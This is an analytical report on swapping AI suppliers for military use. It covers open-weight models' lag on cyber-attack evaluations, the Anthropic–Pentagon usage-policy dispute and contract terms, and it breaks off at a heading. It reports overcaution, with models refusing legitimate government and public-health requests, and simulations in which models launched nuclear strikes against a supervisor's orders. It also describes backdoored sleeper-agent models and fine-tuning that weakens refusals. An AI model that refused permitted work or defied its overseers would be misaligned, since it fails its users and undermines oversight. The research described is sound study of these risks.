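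Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks run from four to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking problems and in simulated company networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short problems, but a model almost seven months older in the networks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than problems. Its earlier tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months. At Epoch AI, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

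Open-weight models can be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An operator could spend some of that saving on more attempts or a better harness. But the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a US armed force may not want them on its networks at any price.

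A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the extra ability matters to a particular user. A six-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one for some jobs but can't finish others.

### Summarising reports

A customer who uses a model to summarise reports can probably switch to another without losing much. The facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to know them. A poor summary doesn't affect the next one. An analyst can also compare the summary with the report and will often notice if something important is missing.

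Suppose the leading model misses an important point in 1 report out of 100 and its replacement in 4. The replacement's error rate is four times as high, but over a batch of forty reports the expected number of misses rises from 0.4 to 1.6, or about one extra miss for the analyst. A second pass by the same model, or a harness that makes it cite a passage for each claim, might prevent some of the extra misses.

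These error rates are invented, and there is little published evidence on this particular job. FitzGerald and colleagues tested questions about doctrine, which is a related task. Short cyber problems are less similar to the job, but models also perform similarly on them when each task is separate. UC Today reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved more than 85 per cent of AISI's "apprentice" problems, and that GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well.

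Wei and Shu list summarising among the tasks an outside model can do well while the state keeps control of the surrounding system. They recommend converting every model's output into a common format before the rest of the system uses it, so that later steps don't come to depend on the peculiarities of one supplier's output. The proposal suits summaries, which are just text for a person to read.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes much further, arguing that intelligence is "increasingly a property of the system, not the model". He says open models had already reached parity for most tasks by March 2026, so a government that holds the weights has little need of any particular vendor. This may well be roughly right for routine office work, but within a month AISI's tests of Mythos Preview cast doubt on it as a general claim.

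The argument for swapping is also weaker when nobody reads the originals. If a system condenses 100,000 intercepted messages overnight and passes on only the 50 that the model rates as important, the analyst cannot tell what it left out. Using a model that is slightly worse at recognising unusual messages could then have serious consequences, and the customer might not find out.

### Long cyber operations

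In a cyber operation, unlike a batch of summaries, each step depends on the one before. The attacker has to find a way into a network, steal a password, use it to reach another machine, gain higher privileges there and continue from there. One mistake the model doesn't notice can end the attempt.

AISI built a simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Both models are made by Anthropic, and both had the same limit on how much text they could process. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6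 of 10 attempts.

Models that looked much alike on apprentice problems differed widely on a long chain because small differences in reliability compound with each step. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and every step has to succeed, it completes 32 steps with probability *p*^32. At the error rates in the summarising example, a model that fails 1 step in 100 finishes about 72 per cent of its attempts, while one that fails 4 in 100 finishes about 27 per cent. To go from completing 3 attempts in ten to 6, a model only has to raise its reliability per step from about 96 to 98 per cent. The formula simplifies the real simulation, where models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. Irregular, a security testing firm, came to a similar view after testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive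 Security Benchmarks* suggests that the remaining gap to the best closed models lies less in knowledge of cybersecurity than in keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks.

A harness can help with those things, so it might make up for a weaker model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models by having them attack a defended network with no supporting software. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. The firm then gave "Claude Sonnet" an attack harness and says that its performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* treats this as the same Sonnet 5 and says that software closed a 67-point gap.

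That reading goes beyond what Booz Allen published, which includes no score for either Sonnet or Mythos with the harness. Without the Mythos score, the experiment cannot show that the harness makes the models interchangeable, because Mythos might have improved too. The firm also doesn't describe how much hacking expertise its engineers built into the harness. Booz Allen sells cyber products, so it benefits if customers conclude that they should worry about whole systems, though that conclusion may still be correct.

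A harness seems less able to substitute for the model in finding unknown software flaws. Booz Allen reports that nearly every model found a flaw the firm had planted in a small program, but only Anthropic's frontier models identified a genuine flaw in a large software library, and only one version of Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it. However, the same paragraph of the report gives all nine frontier models tested a score of zero on the library flaw, and The Next Web points out that the firm never reconciles the two statements. The result suggests a real difference between models, but confirming it would take a cleaner test.

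AISI has since produced stronger evidence that the choice of model can determine whether an attack succeeds. Its newer simulation, Zero Energy, imitates a better-protected company and has no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

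The conditions were easier than in a real operation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons: no human defenders were watching, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows security feature, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the attacker a better starting position than AISI intended. These are good reasons to doubt that Astra could take over any well-run company, but they matter less for comparing the models, because Sol attacked the same network and failed. AISI also notes that better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve results, though it did not measure by how much. A military cyber unit has skilled operators, so it would probably lose less by falling back to a weaker model than these unaided runs suggest.

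For long autonomous work, then, a customer can't immediately replace the model of a developer with a clear lead, but the lead is often short. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But Opus 4.6, a model from February, had also reached only about step 17. A customer that had to fall back on Kimi K3 that summer would have gone back about five months and lost most of its chance of finishing the attack without human help.

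## Do the developer's trained-in limits survive customisation?

A new supplier's model differs from the old one in behaviour as well as ability. Each developer trains its model to decline some requests and to handle others in a certain way, and these traits are part of the model's weights. If they survive adaptation for military work, the developer can influence an armed force without access to its computers, and perhaps without meaning to.

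### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. At this stage the model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and has no habit of refusing requests. The developer then trains it on examples of good replies. Next, the model writes several replies to the same request, people or another model score them, and training adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If refusing to explain how to make a bomb scores higher than explaining it, the model learns to refuse.

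Training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests, not a stored list of forbidden subjects. The model extends this tendency to new requests that resemble the ones in its training, so it sometimes refuses things its developer would have allowed. For example, it might refuse to translate an intercepted call about a planned murder for an analyst, because the request uses many of the same words as a request for help with a murder.

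Training also gives a model dispositions, or habits of judgement, such as how readily it qualifies a claim, which of several options it puts first, and how it interprets an unclear threat. Developers shape some of these on purpose. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, meant to teach the model how to think and not just what to do, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). Other dispositions come from the training documents without anyone choosing them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that models' answers can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data".

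Suppose the intercepted call contains a phrase that could be either a threat or a joke. If the model was trained to refuse such calls, it would decline to translate this one. A filter outside the model would block the request before the model read it, and whoever ran the filter could turn it off. A contract term would not affect the translation, though the agency might be in breach. A disposition, such as a tendency to choose the milder reading, would affect the translation itself, and the analyst might never learn that there was another reading.

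### What Anthropic changed for government users

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov mostly describes greater skill and fewer refusals. The company says the models refuse less often when working with classified material, and are better at interpreting cybersecurity data and handling languages and dialects that matter for national security. It has also said that it wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, but it did not say whether Claude Gov was one of them.

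The commercial model's refusals had caused real trouble. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the record before the D.C. Circuit showed that Claude had refused some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The article, from a conservative outlet, is not a careful guide to the case, since it attributes both the majority opinion and the dissent to the same judge. But the refusals it lists are the kind Claude Gov was supposed to fix.

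The best-documented episode occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The court's order does not describe the prompts, but they may have been about dangerous pathogens, a subject that a public health agency has to ask about and that commercial models tend to handle cautiously. Anthropic said it acted promptly, but in the emails that Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged from December 2025, the company described the matter as "now almost resolved", so the fix may have taken a while.

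The government's lawyers referred to this episode repeatedly and listed it among their reasons for no longer trusting Anthropic, along with the company's questions about military uses, its usage restrictions and its query about the sensitive operation abroad. They argued from this loss of trust that there was a substantial risk that Anthropic would interfere with military operations.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw the episode as an ordinary mismatch between a product and a customer. It found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously, or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Undisputed evidence showed that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions.

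The court was right that the episode is poor evidence of bad faith, because a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to begin with refusals that every user could see. The episode does support the more modest complaint that limits designed for the public can obstruct lawful government work, and that an agency without the weights may have to wait for the developer to remove those limits. That gives the developer some leverage, though in this case Anthropic used its position to make the model more permissive.

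It is unclear whether Anthropic also trained its two disputed restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, into Claude Gov. The district court described the usage policy for the Department's work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. The appeals court emphasised training instead, and National Law Review reports that the court counted embedding restrictions in a model as "manipulating" the product. Both descriptions can be true, because a model might refuse some requests that a policy also forbids while carrying out many others that break the policy just as clearly, since a single prompt often doesn't show what a larger programme is for. The district court's order does not list what Claude Gov still refuses.

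### Refusal rates on military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues, the EdgeRunner AI team that tuned a laptop model on military documents, also measured how often models refuse legitimate military questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of questions, which the team put to 31 public models and three military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2 per cent. Models also replied without properly answering, at rates from zero to 21.3 per cent.

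EdgeRunner AI sells a military model, so it gains if customers think ordinary models are unusable. The highest refusal rate among 34 models is also a poor guide to the typical rate. The spread is still useful evidence, because if one model refuses nearly everything and others answer most of the same questions, the refusals come from developers' choices rather than a general property of language models. Deflections matter too, because a busy user may mistake a vague answer for the best one available.

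A customer that holds the weights can train refusals away without the developer's help. But Anthropic itself made the changes to Claude Gov, so it decided how far they went. The Department could only accept the result, ask for more or go elsewhere.

### Michael's argument about Claude's "soul"

Removing refusals would not answer Michael's public objection of March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him telling CNBC that the Department could not have a company with a different policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports him saying that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour as a result. Semafor reports that he was content for Boeing to build commercial jets with Claude but did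 not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it.

Michael was worried about a model's dispositions, specifically that it would accept a task and do it in a way that reflects its developer's values. In principle, a model could give an engineer five designs with the most cautious one first, or give an officer a list of options that leaves out the harshest.

The body armour example is much less convincing. Armour protects people, so a preference for ethical conduct gives a model no obvious reason to design it badly, and manufacturers test armour by shooting at it before they sell it. Gizmodo also found it odd that the military was still using a model that the military itself had described as a unique threat. Michael's concern makes more sense for work that can't be physically tested, such as assessing an adversary's intentions or recommending a response. Researchers have studied how models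 handle that kind of work, mostly in simulated crises.

### The same crisis, different models

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a test from 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues report what seven models released in 2024 recommended. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

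The models also often recommended milder and less interventionist action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The developers include American, French and Chinese companies, so it is hard to imagine that they all intended this. More likely, the models learned it from what people have written about those countries.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how models behave when an opponent responds to them, which a single recommendation can't show. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven kinds of crisis. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, without seeing what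 the other had chosen. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcement didn't have to match the action, and the models used this to bluff.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 4. The ranking depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline:

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
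| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |

One of the models, evidently GPT-5.2, seemed passive when it had unlimited time but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. An official who tested it only on open-ended scenarios would have misjudged how it acts under time pressure.

These percentages come from very few games. Payne's totals imply that Claude's perfect record rests on six games and GPT-5.2's zero on four. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The more robust finding is that no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw in any of the 21 games, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

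That result doesn't fit well with the idea that Claude is reluctant to fight. In the CSIS test, a Claude model was among the least inclined to escalate, while in Payne's games a later one bluffed, competed and usually won. The two studies used different versions of Claude and different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But they suggest that nobody can predict how a model will act in a crisis from its developer's published values.

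Many developers' models seem to share some tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two earlier sets of simulations. In the first, from 2024, all five models escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. In the second, from 2025, researchers tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not reduce the danger and that models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders. A customer worried about this sort of behaviour would gain little by changing supplier.

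None of these exercises closely resembles the work of a real headquarters. The models played heads of state or gave advice that nobody had to act on, whereas a real officer can question or ignore a recommendation. Each of Payne's games had a winner, which may have encouraged the players to keep escalating. A model might also treat an invented war as fiction and escalate because stories about crises usually do. The Payne and CSIS simulations used commercial or openly available models, so the results are not direct evidence of how Claude Gov or any other government version would respond.

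### Which traits remain after further training?

Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that further training on harmless material can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. An agency that tunes a model on its own manuals might therefore end up with one that refuses less often.

Habits of judgement may last longer. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied more than 30 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors such as letting the wording of a choice affect the decision. They fine-tuned models repeatedly to see how much the biases varied by chance, then swapped the fine-tuning data between models built on different base models. Models that shared a base resembled each other more closely than models tuned on the same data, which suggests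 that fine-tuning was not the main source of the biases.

This suggests that specialist training for a military customer may change a model's knowledge and style but leave much of its judgement unchanged. The evidence is indirect. The researchers used fairly small open models and general-purpose instructions, and a bias in a textbook decision problem differs from a preference for restraint in war. Heavier training aimed at a particular habit might well remove it.

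Deliberately planted behaviour can also survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They report that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. This gives some support to the government's worry about hidden changes in new versions, but the experiment doesn't show that traits nobody planted are as persistent.

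Traits can even pass from one model to another through data that looks meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls if it shared the first model's base, but the effect generally disappeared if the base was different. Military fine-tuning often relies on text written by other models, as EdgeRunner's did, so the finding matters to contractors as well as laboratories. It also limits how far Michael's metaphor of pollution applies. A contractor who used Claude's output to train a model with a different base would probably not pass on Claude's hidden preferences in this way, although any opinions visible in the text could still have an effect.

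Models' behaviour may also carry over from one generation to the next. Payne compares his results with an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in a repeated game where players can cooperate or betray each other. In that study, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees striking parallels with how the newer models behaved in his nuclear games. If he is right, each company's methods shape its models' behaviour in a recognisable way that lasts from version to version. But the comparison covers three companies and depends partly on interpretation, so this is only a suggestion worth testing.

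### Why a disposition is harder to find than a refusal

When a model refuses, the user knows at once and can complain. Pre-deployment tests should also catch refusals, since a few hundred prompts will usually expose even an uncommon one, and it can be recognised without statistical analysis.

A small difference in judgement takes far more work to detect. Suppose one model recommends restraint in 50 per cent of crises and another in 55 per cent. A tester would need roughly 1,600 scenarios for each model, four times as many as CSIS wrote, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Someone would still have to decide which model was too cautious, and experienced officers might disagree.

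So explicit refusals caused most of the friction between Claude and its government users, but they are also the easiest trait to find and remove. The disease-control episode and Claude Gov are direct evidence of this. It is also well established that models from different developers give different advice in the same imaginary crisis. Experiments on smaller models and other traits suggest, but only indirectly, that these differences persist in a version tuned for military use. It is unknown whether they have ever changed a real military decision.

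If they do persist, they give the developer influence but not much leverage. Anthropic and the Department could bargain over removing a refusal, but neither can bargain over a tendency it hasn't noticed. The Department is better placed than outside researchers to look for one, since it could run the same few thousand scenarios on Claude Gov, the commercial Claude and a rival's model, and compare the answers.

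## What do the usage terms forbid, and can they be enforced?

Anthropic's usage policy was open to negotiation, unlike a hidden tendency in Claude, and the two sides argued over it for months. The policy was "a purely contractual limit", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so its value to Anthropic depended on its wording, who had agreed to it and what the company could do after a breach.

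### Anthropic's policy and the January memorandum

Anthropic's policy for the Department's work was looser than its policy for the public. As of January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court's order summarises the policy but doesn't reproduce it, so it is unclear from the order how many people a search must cover to count as "mass", or how much a human must do for a weapon not to count as "autonomous".

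The Department of War's competing policy is public in full. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). He gave them 180 days, until 8 July. He also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

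Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also wanted systems whose parts the Department could replace without the main contractor's help. He thought speed was more important than avoiding "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model doesn't reliably do what people intend.

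Separately, Hegseth ruled out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and ordered tests of objectivity within 90 days.

### From autumn 2025 to 4 March 2026

In the talks over GenAI.mil, the Department wanted its contractors and their subcontractors to have the same freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The court's order lists the two restrictions Anthropic kept, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, but not the ones it agreed to drop.

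Anthropic's reasons for keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance were largely practical. It did not think Claude could conduct such warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It was also concerned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. But it also said that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results alone might not have changed its position.

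The most disputed exchange took place in early December. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of such a discussion. The exchange probably took place at the 4 December meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic proposed exceptions by real-time call.

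The court saw this as an offer to relax the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Michael saw it as a demand for an "approval role". Both descriptions are reasonable. An exception allows the customer more than a flat ban does. But an officer with ten minutes to act can't depend on reaching an executive by phone, and whoever took the call would be ruling on a particular military operation. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing on a list of exceptions in advance, with missile defence as an obvious candidate.

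Neither man is a neutral witness. Amodei was defending his company, and Michael held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI, according to financial disclosures cited in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026). Their emails are better evidence than their later recollections because the two men wrote them while a deal still seemed possible. The emails became public at the end of June, and Dellinger's *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (2026) includes the court document that contains them.

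On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails. He said they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Michael found them "just not workable". He also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", which suggests that Amodei had tried to treat the two differently.

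Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable" and said the Department's other suppliers had never raised them. He then set the deadline of 27 February. On 26 February, Amodei complained to Michael that the Department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

According to Coinlive, a minor outlet relaying other reports, Amodei wrote in a leaked memorandum to staff that the Department had proposed late in the talks to delete a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". This is a second-hand report of one negotiator's account. If it is accurate, the two sides were close enough to agreement that a single clause about data mattered a great deal.

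The talks continued after the designation. Michael had by then called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", according to Gizmodo, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the formal letter designating it a supply chain risk.

### What other suppliers' terms allow

OpenAI has published selected clauses of its agreement. The 28 February version lets the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", then adds limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The Department also may not use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

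After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Department added two clauses on 2 March that forbid intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. OpenAI says the Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions.

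Evidence about Google's and xAI's terms comes from press reports. Scientific American reports that both companies, like OpenAI, agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he wanted the same terms for every supplier. Google and xAI may therefore have accepted something close to "all lawful uses", but OpenAI's agreement shows how much the sentences after that phrase can matter.

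Civilian agencies buy many of their models through the GSA, which drafted its own clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes and attacks the clause's central term, an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned contractors that the clause would also override their own AI licence terms, including those the government had already accepted. A usage policy like Anthropic's would have had little force against such a clause.

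The GSA revised its proposal in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version pulled back from the sweeping licence and required the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating the contract for cause.

Open-weight models usually come with a standard public licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which EdgeRunner AI tuned for military work, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence gives anyone a permanent right to use, alter and share the model for any purpose. Its conditions mostly concern copyright notices and patents.

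The table shows how each text applies to two cases. In the first, an agency buys commercial data about Americans in bulk and analyses it with a model. In the second, a model controls a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval.

| Text | Where the wording comes from | Bulk data about Americans | Weapon without human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the Department | A court's summary | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance | Forbidden |
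| "Any lawful use", January 2026 | The full memorandum | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Clauses that OpenAI published | Probably allowed | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Clauses that OpenAI published | Forbidden if the purpose is to monitor Americans | As on 28 February |
| Google and xAI | Press reports | Allowed if lawful, if the reports are right | Allowed if lawful, if the reports are right |
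| GSA draft, March 2026 | The GSA's published draft | Allowed if lawful | Written for GSA contracts, not weapons |
| GSA proposal, June 2026 | A published proposed rule | Probably depends on the seller's terms | Written for GSA contracts, not weapons |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss-20b) | The full licence | No restriction | No restriction |

### Buying data about Americans

Suppose an office in the Department buys a year of location records for ten million phones from a data broker. The office then asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives and list everyone who attended a certain protest. Analysts could already do this for a few phones, but a model could do it for all ten million.

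US law restricts how the government takes such records more than how it buys them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, generally requires police to get a warrant for a person's past location records from a phone company. The court did not decide whether the government may buy similar records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department, told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not believe *Carpenter* required a warrant.

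OpenAI's agreement names two other sources of law, but neither closes this gap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act mainly regulates methods such as wiretapping. Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to follow rules for information about Americans, but the Department's manual on those rules treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. Fortune (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that agencies could lawfully buy such data and might end up conducting mass surveillance by using AI to analyse it.

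A contract that allows all lawful uses would therefore probably permit the search, though using it to target people for protesting could break other laws. Amodei made a similar point to Michael, noting that US law permits some domestic surveillance. In a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set limits because the technology was outpacing the law.

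Anthropic's policy would very likely forbid a search of ten million phones, since that is "mass" by any ordinary meaning. It is less clear whether the policy would forbid a search of 500 phones.

OpenAI's February wording offered much less protection. A government lawyer could argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information", and that monitoring under the Department's own rules is not "unconstrained". OpenAI reported that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan any. That may be true, but an office analysing records it has lawfully bought might not consider its work surveillance. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes observers' suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than the ones Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic, and on surveillance the February wording supports that suspicion.

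The March amendment is considerably stronger because it expressly covers commercially acquired data. The Department could argue that the amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", mean it forbids only what the law already forbids. But that reading would make the reference to purchased data almost pointless, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. If the office bought the same records to trace a foreign agent's contacts, and the model profiled thousands of Americans in the process, the Department could say it had not set out to monitor them. Anthropic had warned of this sort of accident, saying that Claude might collect more than the user intended.

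If Coinlive's account is right, the Department asked Anthropic to delete a clause on bulk data a few days before it accepted OpenAI's amendment on purchased data. The Department may have changed its position because of public criticism, or it may have found a ban on deliberate monitoring easier to accept than a ban on bulk analysis. The second explanation would fit the difference in wording, but testing it would require the exact text of Anthropic's clause.

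### A weapon that chooses its own targets

The second case is a drone that circles over a battlefield, picks out vehicles that match a description and attacks them. An officer launches it and sets the area, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

No treaty that the United States has joined bans such weapons as a class. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. It does not expressly require a person to approve each attack. Defense One (2026) concludes that under the January memorandum, AI need only meet the same legal standard that the Department applies to any other use of force.

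The Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's agreement cites the version of 25 January 2023, which defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

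Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including certain operator-supervised defences that protect bases or ships from sudden missile attacks. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The drone could therefore be lawful and comply with the directive if it had passed legal review and testing and senior officials had approved it.

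Anthropic's policy would forbid Claude from controlling the drone, whatever those officials decided. It is less clear whether the policy applies if Claude only writes some of the drone's software, or studies old footage to improve a targeting program that runs without Claude. The court's summary doesn't specify how directly Claude would have to be involved in the killing for the policy to apply.

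OpenAI's wording would probably not forbid the drone. Its ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control", and the directive requires human judgement but does not require a human to approve each strike. The cloud-only arrangement would not rule out the drone either if it stayed in contact with a data centre.

OpenAI says its agreement holds the Department to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they later change. The published clauses only partly support this. The sentence about testing weapons cites the directive by date, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy". If the Department relaxed that policy, it could argue that the contractual limit had loosened too. Such a change is a real possibility, because Hegseth's memorandum ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance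 into line with it.

### Who made the promise?

The Department's platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so an analyst who violated it might work for an agency that had made no commitment to Anthropic.

The integrator can pass the policy on by including it in its own contract with the agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, generally lets agencies accept the usual licence terms for commercial software if those terms are consistent with federal law. The agency then makes its promise to the integrator and has no contract with the developer, which lawyers call a lack of "privity". When the Department signs an agreement directly with a developer, as it did with OpenAI, it makes the promise to the developer.

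The government can impose its terms on developers through this supply chain more easily than developers can impose theirs on the government. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the GSA's June proposal would require contractors to impose its data rules on their whole supply chain, including developers that had never signed the government's contract. A developer can ask an integrator to pass its usage policy on to the government, but it has no comparable set of rules to make the integrator do so.

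### The operation in Venezuela

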